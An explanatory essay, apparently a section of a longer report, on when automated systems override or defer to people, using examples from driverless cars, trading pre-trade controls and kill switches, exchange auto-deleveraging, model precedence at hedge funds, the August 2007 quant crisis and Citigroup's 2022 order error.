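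The simulation predicts that refusing every takeover would have led to 29 more contacts, or about one for every 210,000 miles. The drivers could still have been right to take over, even though such contacts are rare. If they took over once every 20,000 miles, or 305 times in total, about 10% of the takeovers would have prevented a contact. A needless takeover by a trained driver does very little harm, so the car should obey all of them, just as it should obey a stop request that has only a 5% chance of being justified.

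The study is limited because Waymo ran the simulations itself and had to assume how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted to a car that kept going. A small error in those assumptions can turn a near miss into a collision or the reverse. The drivers were also professionals paid to watch the road, so their record is a poor guide to how an ordinary owner would do. The 29 contacts show how often a takeover helped, but to work out how often the human is right in a disagreement, we would also need to know how often a takeover was pointless or made things worse.

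Waymo's more recent safety claims rest mainly on comparing its driverless cars' crashes with those of human drivers. These comparisons measure how safe the cars are overall, which matters more to most people, but they provide no takeovers to replay because the cars have no driver.

### Why nobody knows how often cars refuse

None of the nine road incidents described here, including the San Francisco power cut and the Wuhan stoppage, was clearly a refusal by design. The most likely example is the cars that ignored hand signals in Austin, but the changing lights there suggest another explanation.

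Cars may refuse more often than these nine cases suggest. Even if the nine were a random sample of failed interventions and none was a refusal, the true share could be as high as about 28%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. The sample is also far from random. Reporters hear about a car that blocks an ambulance, but nobody outside the company notices when a car correctly rejects bad advice and drives on. Waymo's example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because of a cyclist is a real case of this kind, and it is public only because the company chose to describe it to a senator.

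The available counts don't isolate attempts to intervene. California's stoppage events include any case where a car stood still for two minutes and needed help, whatever the reason. Austin's public dashboard has logged 248 incidents since 2023, including cases where cars didn't follow police directions, but the city doesn't verify the reports. San Francisco's fire department logged about 50 written reports of interference in 2023. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) complained that Waymo and its then rival Cruise didn't disclose their own counts.

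California is beginning to collect better records. Since July 2026, police there have been able to write a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must pass it to the state's motor vehicle department within 72 hours, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*. From July 2028, companies will also have to report how quickly they respond to incidents, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. But an officer can record only what the car did. The logs are needed to determine whether it misread a hand signal, never detected it, or recognised it and gave priority to something else.

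The companies keep those logs and have commercial reasons not to share them. Waymo voluntarily released its figures for the power cut but stressed that it could still claim similar data was confidential. SFMTA wants regulators to reject such claims for stops on public roads, so that cities can at least find out where the stops happened and how long they lasted. That information would help an ambulance service plan its routes. A regulator would also need a record of each instruction the car received, how it responded, and why, in order to count refusals.

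## How do trading systems block human orders?

A company's logs are often needed to tell whether a car refused an instruction or simply failed. Refusals in trading are usually easier to identify, because the software compares an order with a number that someone chose in advance. For example, a trader who wants 5,000 shares at $20 each might type 5,000,000, turning a $100,000 order into a $100 million one. The table lists the checks between the trader's keyboard and a completed trade. It combines checks based on European and American rules, so no real order would go through all of them in this form, but the sequence is much the same in both places.

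| Check | What it looks at | Who sets the limit | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry screen | Whether the trader may trade this instrument | The firm | The firm, by changing the trader's permissions |
| Soft block | Unusual size or price | The firm, sometimes the trader | The trader |
| Hard block | Maximum size, value and price | Trading, risk and compliance staff together | The firm, for one trade, with two approvals |
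| Execution algorithm | Running total and number of repetitions | The firm | A designated member of staff |
| Broker's limits | The client's total orders against its credit | The broker | The broker alone |
| Price band | Price against the recent average | The exchanges and their regulator | Nobody who is trading |
| Trading halt | Large or sudden price moves | The exchanges and their regulator | The exchange |

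### Blocks inside the trader's firm

The main European rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The regulation covers firms engaged in algorithmic trading. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which treats trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any detail of an order, such as its timing or quantity, even if a person approves every order before it goes out. The rules therefore cover an order that a person types and software then splits into pieces.

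If the trader has permission to trade the share, the next check is a soft block, which warns the trader that the order is close to a limit. Firms don't have to use soft blocks, though ESMA strongly recommends them. It also recommends that dismissing one require some effort, such as retyping the order's details. This is a better test than an "OK" button, because someone who typed 5,000,000 instead of 5,000 is unlikely to make the same mistake twice. The warning should also reach the staff who monitor trading, so that a second person may notice the order.

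A firm may let traders set their own soft blocks if it trains them to do so. A trader who finds the warnings annoying may set the blocks too high to be useful. As a check, FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, suggests that staff record why they released a blocked order and that a supervisor later review whether the reasons were good enough.

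A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. European firms must block orders by value as well as by number of shares, because each limit misses mistakes that the other catches. Suppose a firm's limits are 100,000 shares and $10 million. An order for 5,000,000 shares at $20 breaks both. But if a trader who wants $5,000 worth of a $3,000 share types 5,000 in the quantity box, the order is worth $15 million, and only the value limit stops it. An order for 5,000,000 shares at 10 cents is worth $500,000, so only the share limit stops it. Price collars help block orders with mistyped prices.

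Trading systems can also block a correct order of normal size. The firm must set overall risk limits, based on factors such as its capital, strategy and experience, and block any order that risks breaching them. If it allows itself $50 million of exposure and already has $45 million, it should block an $8 million purchase that would add to the total, even if the purchase is below the maximum order size.

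ESMA doesn't consider a block hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it. It says traders shouldn't be able to change a hard block's limits or get round it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones, even with a colleague's consent. Any change to the limits should follow a thorough review and involve the risk management and compliance functions.

The regulation allows a blocked order through under the exceptional procedure described earlier, in which risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorises it. Under Article 15(6), in *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, the firm, not the trader, may use this procedure, and only for a specific trade and on a temporary basis. The limit still applies to the next order. ESMA's briefing isn't binding, so it can't remove the exception, and ESMA uses the briefing to tell firms to write down the procedure.

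Checking an order can cost the client money when the trader was right. If a client wants $12 million of shares and the price rises by 0.2% while two people check the order, the client pays $24,000 more. The firm can avoid most of this cost by getting large orders approved in advance when it expects them.

### When the algorithm splits the order

Suppose the firm has set its hard block badly and the mistaken order reaches an execution algorithm, which divides it into 5,000 pieces of 1,000 shares. ESMA expects firms to apply their limits to the original order as well as to each piece, and to compare the running total of the pieces with the original order. That comparison catches an algorithm stuck in a loop that keeps buying after it should have finished, but it won't catch this typing mistake, because the original order was for 5,000,000 shares and the total never exceeds that.

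The limit on repetitions may help. If the firm counts each piece as a repetition and allows 200, the system disables itself after buying 200,000 shares. That is 40 times what the trader wanted but only 4% of what the trader typed. Staff ought to find out why the system stopped before turning it back on.

A price collar can fail here if it compares each piece with the latest price, because the algorithm's own buying moves that price. Suppose each piece raises the price by 0.01%. No piece comes close to breaking a 5% collar, yet 5,000 of them would raise the price by about 65%. FINRA suggests comparing later pieces with the price when the first one was sent. With that fixed benchmark, the same 5% collar would stop the algorithm after about 490 pieces.

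### Why the broker controls the client's limits

Many trading firms aren't members of an exchange and reach it through a broker that is. In the United States, the Market Access Rule governs the broker's checks. The text in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires brokers to reject orders that would take a client over its credit limit, exceed sensible limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks.

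The broker has reason to keep control of the client's limit, because it may have to pay for $100 million of shares if the client can't. A client that could raise its own limit would be deciding how much of the broker's money to risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which made the rule, also wanted to protect other traders and the financial system, since a broker's failure can spread losses to firms that had nothing to do with the order.

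Under the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), exclusive control means that only the broker providing access may adjust a client's credit limit during the day, and it can't hand that power to a sister company. The broker may use software from an outside supplier if the supplier is independent of the client and the broker controls the settings. It can delegate some legal checks to a client that is itself a broker and knows the final customer better, but it can never delegate the financial limits.

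The broker must also stop the order before it reaches the exchange. Some firms asked about a method called "chase and cancel", which sends the order and then immediately sends a cancellation. SEC staff rejected it because the order might execute first.

A broker can raise a limit after it has blocked an order, if the broker judges that the circumstances justify a change and records the reasons. A limit can block an order even when the client has enough credit for it, because the guidance allows a broker to divide a client's credit among exchanges. A client with $5 million of credit might get $2 million on each of two exchanges and $1 million on a third. An order for $3 million would then fail on all three, even if the client hadn't used any of its credit. The client would have to split the order or ask the broker to adjust the limits.

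The American rule mainly separates the client from the broker, while Article 15 of the European regulation separates the trader from the firm's risk managers. In practice, American brokers also have to restrain their own traders. FINRA criticises firms that let staff change credit or capital limits during the day without approval, and recommends teaching traders how to request an increase, which someone else then decides on. A trader who types a wrong number is less likely than someone else to notice it, and one with a bonus at stake may be too ready to believe that a larger limit is safe.

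European law treats brokers in a similar way. When a broker gives clients direct electronic access to a market, ESMA expects the broker alone to set and change the limits on those clients' orders, and to keep its controls separate from any that the clients run. An order may therefore pass the client's own hard block and still be stopped by the broker's.

The American rule covers orders that people enter by hand as well as those that computers generate. Firms can rely on manual checks only for orders that stay off electronic systems until they have executed, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone and writes on a paper ticket. The rule doesn't cover ordinary futures contracts. In Europe, Article 15 doesn't apply to trading that involves no algorithm, although ESMA expects firms to guard against mistaken orders there too.

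### Price bands and trading halts

If every earlier check fails, the exchange can still limit the price at which the order trades. American exchanges use a system called limit up-limit down. For most large companies' shares, it sets a band of 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, with wider bands at some times and for other shares. If the average is $20, the shares can't trade below $19 or above $21. A mistaken buy order buys whatever is on offer up to $21. The rest waits at that price or goes back to the sender, depending on the exchange and the type of order.

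The price band applies regardless of who sent the order or why. A buyer with good reason to pay $22 has to wait until the average price rises enough for the band to allow it. Because the band moves with the price, it is much better at stopping a sudden jump than a mistaken order that raises the price slowly over several hours, which it can miss.

If buyers are still stuck at the $21 limit after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes. Nobody can trade the share on any American exchange during the pause, including people whose orders were sensible. Traders can normally still cancel their orders, so the firm has five minutes to discover its mistake and withdraw whatever hasn't executed. Separate circuit breakers stop the whole American stock market for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close early enough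 in the session, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

According to the SEC, brokers must enforce exchange rules on trading halts before sending an order, so a broker's software should reject a new order for a halted share if it breaks those rules. In Europe, each exchange sets its own thresholds for a halt. If a firm's algorithm triggers a halt, the European Commission's regulation requires the firm's monitoring system to alert staff within five seconds.

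### Getting the orders back

Someone at the firm may notice the mistake while the algorithm is still buying. Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation requires the firm to have a kill functionality that can immediately cancel its unexecuted orders on every market it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the trader, algorithm or client behind each order, which lets it withdraw the mistaken order without cancelling the others.

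One firm may trade through several separate systems, so the rule doesn't require a single button. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) accepts a combination of switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all the orders or any group of them at once. The 2026 briefing says a firm should be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent, which prevents the supplier from blocking an emergency stop.

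Cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through. If the algorithm from the earlier example stops after 490 pieces, the firm owns 490,000 shares that cost about $10 million, though the trader wanted only $100,000 worth. Selling them all at once could push the price down as sharply as the buying pushed it up.

Stopping an algorithm can do harm in other ways. Suppose it buys shares and then sells futures to limit the firm's losses if the market falls. If someone stops it between the two steps, the firm owns the shares without that protection. Article 14 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, to plan how they will manage the orders and positions left behind, and to test those plans every year. A firm that plans this well can safely obey more requests to stop, just as a car can if it pulls onto the shoulder instead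 of braking where it is.

### Do firms run these controls properly?

After a Citigroup trader's mistaken order set off a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, the EU's national regulators jointly examined firms' controls in 2024. ESMA reports that most firms had built checks into their trading, but often set and managed them differently, and not always robustly. In its briefing, ESMA says firms should use data to set their limits, test the controls before using them, and test again after any event that suggests a control has failed.

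The traders in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor its trading in real time. ESMA doesn't regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders. It also rules out the IT department, because IT staff lack the powers and tools to challenge a trader. A colleague who can't refuse a trader adds little protection when a warning appears and the trader insists that the order is right.

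ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control triggers. Nobody outside the driverless car companies has even this much information about their cars, but the count alone doesn't show how often the trader was right. Suppose a control blocks 50 orders in a month. If traders correct 48 of them and obtain approval for the other two, the limit is probably about right. If they obtain approval for 40, the limit is probably too low, or the approvals have become automatic. A firm has to record what happened after each block to tell these cases apart.

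*Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks on orders, and many ran them on an internal server that stopped any order that broke a limit from leaving the firm. But some hadn't clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the checks, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well. When nobody is clearly responsible for a limit, a trader who wants it raised may ask whoever is most likely to agree.

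The FCA worked mainly from the firms' own assessments and documents, with further data and meetings on particular points, so "adequate" doesn't mean that it tested each system with a bad order. It asked two of the firms for formal attestations to make sure they made progress, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Ten specialist trading firms are also a small sample, and large banks may have older and more complicated systems.

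The FCA's November 2026 update, *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026), lists algorithmic trading controls first among its resilience topics. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the FCA had identified failures that left gaps in monitoring undetected and led to unintended trading positions.

FINRA examiners in the United States have found that some brokers raise a limit temporarily and don't make sure that it goes back down. If a broker raises a client's limit from $5 million to $120 million for one genuine order and forgets to lower it, a mistaken $100 million order will pass the next morning. FINRA recommends checking any automatic process that restores the old limit.

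### When the exchange closes a client's position

Besides blocking trades, some exchanges close positions that clients are trying to keep. This is common in perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of an asset such as bitcoin and never expire. Clients deposit only a fraction of a contract's value, called margin, so a modest price move can wipe out their whole deposit.

Suppose a client deposits $10,000 and uses it to buy contracts on 1,000 units of an asset at $100 each, a position worth $100,000. The client's equity is the deposit plus any gain or minus any loss. At a price p, it is 10,000 + 1,000 × (p − 100), which reaches zero at $90. This is the bankruptcy price. If the exchange waited until then, any further fall would leave it with a loss, so it acts earlier. Say its rules require equity of at least 5% of the position's current value. The client falls below that level when

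10,000 + 1,000 × (p − 100) = 0.05 × 1,000 × p,

which gives a price of about $94.74. At that point the exchange's software starts to sell the position. This is liquidation, and the client can't cancel it by insisting that the price will recover.

The client can prevent liquidation by adding money in time. Another $4,500 would lower the trigger from $94.74 to $90. But in a fast market, the price may reach the trigger before the client has seen a warning. The option to add money may then be of little practical use, as with a driver who has ten seconds to take over.

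Liquidation doesn't always raise enough money. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) uses a simple model in which the price falls in proportion to the size of the sale. Suppose the price has fallen to $94.50 when the selling starts, and each unit sold lowers it by another 1.5 cents. Selling 1,000 units lowers the price by $15, so the average sale price is $87. That is $3 below the bankruptcy price, which leaves the exchange short by $3,000. A client with half the position and half the deposit would have sold at an average of $90.75 and left no shortfall. Large positions are therefore riskier for the exchange even when the client has put up the same proportion of margin.

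An exchange first covers shortfalls from an insurance fund, which it builds up partly from fees. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* explains that if the fund runs out, the exchange uses automatic deleveraging, closing some of its clients' profitable positions and using part of the profit to cover the rest. For example, if a loss is $3,000 and the fund has only $1,000 left, the remaining $2,000 comes from those clients. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2022) gives an early example from the trading platform dYdX, which started its insurance fund with $600,000 and allowed deleveraging only once the fund was empty.

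How much each winner loses depends heavily on the rule for choosing among them. Suppose an exchange must take $2,000 from three clients with profits of $23,000, $10,000 and $7,000. If all three contribute in proportion to their profits, each loses 5%, or $1,150, $500 and $350. If the exchange instead ranks them in a queue, usually by some combination of profit and leverage, the first client may lose the whole $2,000 and the others nothing. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) cites an estimate by Chitra that 95% of perpetual trading volume is on exchanges that use a queue.

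Losing the position can do more harm than losing part of the profit. The first client, who had enough margin and had broken no rule, may have sold 1,000 contracts to protect 1,000 units of the asset he or she owns. If the exchange closes the contracts at a market price of $87 and the price then falls to $80, the client loses another $7,000 on the asset, with no gain on the contracts to offset it.

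The case for deleveraging is that an exchange that owes more than it has can't pay all its clients in full, so somebody has to bear the loss. Clients also accept the rules when they open an account, but that consent means less if they don't know their place in the queue or how much is left in the fund. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that the exchange Hyperliquid publishes its rules and runs them on a system anyone can inspect. Hyperliquid was also among the exchanges that used deleveraging in the October 2025 crypto liquidations.

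The closest equivalent in traditional finance is a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and seller of a contract and guarantees payment to both. When its resources run short, people generally decide how to share the losses, and the legal system settles disputes, according to *Autodeleveraging* (2025). That can take a long time, but it gives a client who was using the position as protection a chance to explain. An automatic system closes the position first, so the client can only complain afterwards.

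## Should a trader be able to overrule the model?

The limits described so far block an order because of its size, its price or the risk it adds, whether or not the trade is a good idea. A market model predicts which prices will rise and which will fall, so its predictions can conflict with a trader's order even when the order is within those limits.

Suppose a fund's model recommends keeping $1 million of an airline's shares, but a trader who has just heard about a strike wants to sell them. The order is far below every limit, so whether the trader may send it depends on the fund's own policy. Some funds practise model precedence, which means the fund follows the model when a member of staff disagrees with it about what to buy or sell.

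Firms that give the model precedence over traders usually do so through a rule for staff, not through the software. The trading system may well accept a trader's order even though sending it breaks the firm's rules. A firm could enforce this rule in software by removing the trader's permission to enter orders by hand. The system would then reject the order because of who sent it, without comparing it with the model's prediction.

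In Europe, firms that trade by algorithm must keep the means to cancel its orders, so the policy must leave someone able to stop the model. A firm can also use the model only as an adviser. ESMA doesn't count a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity as algorithmic trading, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade.

### Why some firms forbid overrides

The best-known example is Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. In a profile of the firm, Lux writes that its traders "never override the models". A weaker source, the vendor edgeful's blog post *jim simons trading strategy*, quotes Simons as wanting "a pure system without humans interfering".

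Simons hinted at the reasoning in an interview for *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007). He compared his approach to growing wheat on thousands of acres, where some stalks do badly but most do well. He said an investor who picks a few companies has to care about each one.

Suppose a model is right on 52% of its trades and gains or loses $1,000 on each. Over 10,000 trades a year, it has 5,200 winners and 4,800 losers, and makes $400,000. On any single trade, though, it is only slightly better than a coin flip. A trader who vetoed its trades at random would be right 48% of the time and could point to many avoided losses, even though the vetoes would reduce profit on average.

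Since a wrong trade costs as much as a right one earns, the decision rule used earlier for cars gives a threshold of 50%, so the trader's judgement is worth following if it is even slightly better than a random veto. But an advantage that small is hard to detect. Telling a 52% success rate from luck with reasonable confidence takes about 2,500 trades. The model makes that many in three months, but a trader who overrides it once a week would need 48 years.

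I think the strongest reason to give the model precedence over the trader is that a firm can test a fixed rule on past prices, but it can't test a trader's future exceptions because nobody knows what they will be. Once staff start making exceptions, the fund's results no longer come only from the strategy the firm tested. If the fund then loses money, it is hard to tell whether the model or the exceptions caused the loss.

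The policy still leaves people in charge of the model. At Renaissance, researchers regularly brought Simons mathematical problems from their work on new strategies. If the trader is right that strikes matter, the firm can add them to the model and check whether that would have helped in the past. ESMA expects European firms to retest an algorithm after any material change, which can include new decision rules or retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. A trader's override gets no such test, though it may be a bigger change than any of those adjustments.

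Renaissance's results make the policy look attractive. Its Medallion fund returned 38.5% a year after fees from the end of 1989 through 2006, according to Teitelbaum. But the same policy would lose money at a firm with a bad model, and one very successful firm isn't enough to tell how much of its success came from forbidding overrides and how much from good models.

### August 2007

The other common argument for giving the model precedence over the trader is that people sell in a panic. In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds had to decide whether to stay with their models during losses that were practically impossible according to those models.

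Most of these funds were market-neutral. They bought some shares and shorted (bet against) an equal value of others, so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August they lost heavily, even though the S&P 500 share index rose on both days. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

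The funds kept their trading records secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, betting that part of the difference will reverse. For each share, the position is proportional to

−(the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday).

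The simulated fund had leverage of 8:1, so each dollar of its own money supported $4 of shares bought and $4 of shares shorted. Before trading costs, its daily returns from Monday to Friday were +2.0%, −4.6%, −11.3%, −11.4% and +23.7%.

The table applies these returns to a fund that keeps its positions at their original size until it decides to cut them. It assumes the fund can get out at the closing price, which is optimistic for a week like that one.

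| What the fund did | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Held everything | −1.7% |
| Sold out on Tuesday evening | −2.6% |
| Halved its positions on Wednesday evening | −7.8% |
| Sold out on Wednesday evening | −14.0% |
| Halved its positions on Thursday evening | −13.6% |
| Sold out on Thursday evening | −25.4% |

Funds that kept their positions therefore did far better than those that closed them late, but a fund that closed its positions on Tuesday did nearly as well as one that kept them. According to Khandani and Lo, many managers had cut their positions before Friday and missed part of the recovery.

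Nobody on Thursday evening knew what Friday would bring, so Friday's gain doesn't prove that the people who overrode their models were wrong. Suppose a manager expected either the 23.7% gain or a repeat of Thursday's 11.4% loss. Holding would have been better on average if the chance of a gain was above 33%. But another bad day might have led the fund's lenders to force it to sell everything. If the forced sale would have lost 50%, the chance of a gain had to be above 68%. A manager who cut positions may have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

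The strategy also makes this disagreement likely. If a share beats the average by 2 percentage points, the strategy shorts it. If the share beats the average by 4 points the next day, the strategy loses money and then doubles the short position, just when a frightened trader wants to get out. Overruling the model gives up an unusually profitable trade if the price is about to reverse, but avoids doubling a bad one if something has permanently changed. The prices up to that evening may look much the same in both cases.

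Cutting positions is quite different from pressing a stop button. A fund has to send new orders, possibly thousands of them, into a falling market, because cancelling orders doesn't close the positions it already holds. This can do a lot of damage, so the earlier argument for obeying most requests to stop doesn't apply here.

Some funds may not have had much choice, because lenders could overrule both the model and the trader. A fund that started the week with $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions would have had about $75 million of capital left by Thursday evening. If it had kept the same positions, its leverage would have risen from 8:1 to nearly 11:1, which its lenders might not have allowed. A fund that resized its positions each day to keep leverage at 8:1 would have lost 5.5% over the week instead of 1.7%.

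Medallion gained 3.9% that August, despite sharp swings, but this is poor evidence for sticking with the model. The Wall Street Journal reported on 10 August that a Renaissance fund had lost 8.7% so far that month. This was almost certainly not Medallion, because the fund was down 7.4% for the year, while Medallion made more than 50% in the first nine months. If the ban on overrides applied to both funds, it can't explain why their results were so different.

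### When everyone has a similar model

Khandani and Lo think the losses began when one or more large market-neutral portfolios were liquidated quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. This pushed down the prices of shares the portfolios had owned and pushed up the prices of those they had shorted. Other funds with the same positions lost money and cut their risk, which pushed prices further in the same directions. On this account, the problem was that too many funds were acting on their models' predictions with borrowed money, and it could have happened even if those predictions were right.

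They illustrate this with a deliberately silly strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even ones. The numbers have no bearing on a company's prospects, but if several large funds follow the strategy and one has to sell quickly, all of them will lose money.

Even a modest cut in positions can cause large losses if many funds make it together. Suppose ten funds hold identical portfolios at 8:1 leverage, and a fund that closes a tenth of its positions moves prices against itself by 0.3%. If only one fund does this, it loses about 2.3% of its capital. If all ten do, prices move by 3% and each fund loses about 23%. Each risk manager who ordered the cut would have been right to expect a small loss if the other nine funds had kept their positions.

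Real portfolios were similar, though not identical. Quantitative managers studied the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used risk software from the same few suppliers. Teitelbaum reports that in June 2007 Renaissance and its rival AQR Capital Management had four of their ten largest shareholdings in common.

A manager who tested a model on past prices would have had little warning. Khandani and Lo simulated their strategy through August and September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and found almost no sign of trouble, which would have reassured anyone using that crisis as a stress test. By 2007, however, far more money was following such strategies. The simulated strategy's average daily return before borrowing had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13%, so a fund needed leverage of almost 9:1 to earn what it had earned at 2:1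 in 1998.

Rare losses can be missing from the record even if the market hasn't changed. Suppose a strategy has a 2% chance of a disastrous loss in any given year. There is about a 50% chance that 34 years of data contain no such loss. A model fitted to those years may assign the disaster zero probability, and the fund may borrow on that basis.

Simons himself said that the laws of financial markets, unlike those of physics, tend to change over time. That is the best argument for sometimes overriding a model, and in principle a person can notice a change that isn't in the data. A trader might have heard in July 2007 that banks were short of cash and guessed that they would sell whatever was easiest to sell.

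There isn't much evidence that people did notice in time. Khandani and Lo's follow-up paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, traces the selling in more detail using records of about 805 million trades. It finds that funds had begun unwinding some positions in July. It identifies two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and another from the market's opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. From 8 August, firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell appear to have withdrawn, which made the price moves worse.

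Khandani and Lo assumed in their first paper that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. In their second, they doubted that even those directly involved fully understood what was going on around them. A trader who saw only one fund's losses couldn't easily tell a temporary rush to sell from a permanent failure of the strategy. Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' records, and they called their explanation tentative in both papers.

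An override in early 2007 to reduce borrowing would probably have done more good than any decision made that Thursday. It would also have been a policy change that the firm could test and apply to the whole fund. But it would have lowered returns while competitors kept borrowing, and a manager who did this a year too early might have lost clients. Khandani and Lo compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all funds would be safer if they borrowed less but each has a reason to borrow more.

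### Do funds run by people do worse?

If overrides usually cost money, we might expect funds that follow rules to beat those that rely on human judgement. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, compared the two using data on more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. They classed a fund as systematic if its description contained any word from a list that included "algorithm", "model" and "computer", and as discretionary otherwise. They looked separately at equity funds, which mainly trade shares, and macro funds, which bet on broader movements, such as those in currencies and interest rates.

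They then subtracted the part of each group's return that an investor could have earned from well-known sources, such as owning shares. The table shows what remained each year, after fees. The last column shows the return divided by its volatility, or how much it varies, because a fund can often raise its return by taking more risk.

| Type of fund | Adjusted return | Volatility | Return divided by volatility |
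|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Discretionary macro | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Discretionary equity | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

The systematic funds are slightly ahead in the last column, but the differences are too small to mean much. Over about eighteen and a half years, chance alone typically shifts a ratio like this by about 0.23. Harvey and colleagues conclude that the funds performed similarly after adjusting for risk, and that investors' distrust of systematic funds wasn't justified. At the end of 2014, systematic funds made up 31% of hedge funds but managed only 26% of the money.

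All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, whose AHL business runs systematic funds, so they had an interest in the answer. But their claim is modest, and they took sensible precautions, such as including funds that had closed, because leaving those out would have made both groups look better.

For overrides, the bigger problem is that the study compares types of fund. A discretionary fund may have no model to override, while a systematic fund's staff may overrule its model in a crisis without the fund's description mentioning it. The results suggest that people and models can both run a fund reasonably well, but they don't show whether a person should be able to interfere with a model that is running one.

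### Testing the overrides themselves

A firm can learn more by recording every request to override the model, including those it refuses. Suppose a trader asks to sell 200,000 shares at $20 and the firm refuses. A week later the price is $19, so the refusal seems to have cost $200,000.

That figure is too high, because the sale would have pushed the price down. If the trader would have received $19.70 on average, the refusal cost $140,000. A firm can estimate this effect fairly well for an ordinary day from its own past trades. It can't do so for a day like 9 August 2007, when overrides matter most, because the result would have depended on how other funds responded to the sale and whether they were about to sell too.

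A firm could test whether its traders know something the model doesn't by tossing a coin to decide whether to allow each override. If the overrides that went ahead did better than those that were refused, the traders would have shown that they do. Comparing the two groups doesn't show this when managers decide which overrides to allow, because they presumably approve the more convincing requests, so the comparison partly measures how good the managers are at choosing.

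The test would be slow. Suppose an override gains $10,000 on average compared with leaving the model alone, but individual results typically vary by $100,000 either way. The firm would need about 800 requests in each group before the gain was twice the size of the random error. At five requests a week, that would take about six years, by which time the firm would probably have replaced both the model and some of the traders. Requests also tend to come in clusters, and fifty in one bad week are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

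Few managers would let a coin toss decide between the trader and the model on a large position in a crisis. They might agree to it for small orders, which barely move the price, but the results would be of little use in deciding whether to let a trader sell the whole portfolio.

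## What happened in markets when controls held, yielded or were missing?

A firm that wants to know whether its traders' overrides help must collect private records for years. But when a trading mistake is large enough, a regulator can demand the records and publish an account of what happened, sometimes timed to the second.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

On 2 May 2022, a client asked Citigroup's London broker to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. Handling the sale would expose the broker to a fall in prices, so a trader set out to offset part of the risk by selling European shares, starting with $58 million worth.

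The order screen had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of index units. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software built a $444 billion basket of orders to sell shares in 349 companies.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the basket's size in a single field, which multiplied the number of units by the index's price. The price feed was down and the software used −1 instead, so the field displayed −58,000,000, which happened to look right to someone selling $58 million of shares. Other fields on the screen displayed the true value.

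At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible. It offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The warnings were right, but the trader chose to override them without scrolling down.

Citigroup's other British regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also investigated. Its *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 warnings. The hard blocks stopped 58 of the orders whatever the trader clicked. The other warnings were soft blocks, including one for any basket worth more than $100 million. That warning, at the bottom of the list, should have shown the basket's total value, but without price data it showed only a message that the software couldn't find the value.

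A second pop-up prompted the trader to confirm what was left, with a stated value of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". The table shows what happened to the basket next, using the FCA's figures, which don't quite add up to the total, presumably because of rounding.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created them | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on the order screen stopped them | 58 | $248bn |
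| The execution system rejected them | 7 | $7bn |
| The execution system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| They stayed live until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, but the orders left live were still more than 400 times the size of the intended trade.

The algorithm was spreading its sales over the whole day, which limited the damage. But it still sold $1.4 billion of shares between 08:56:40 and 09:10:30, 24 times the $58 million the trader wanted to sell. At that average pace, it would have passed $58 million after about 34 seconds. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

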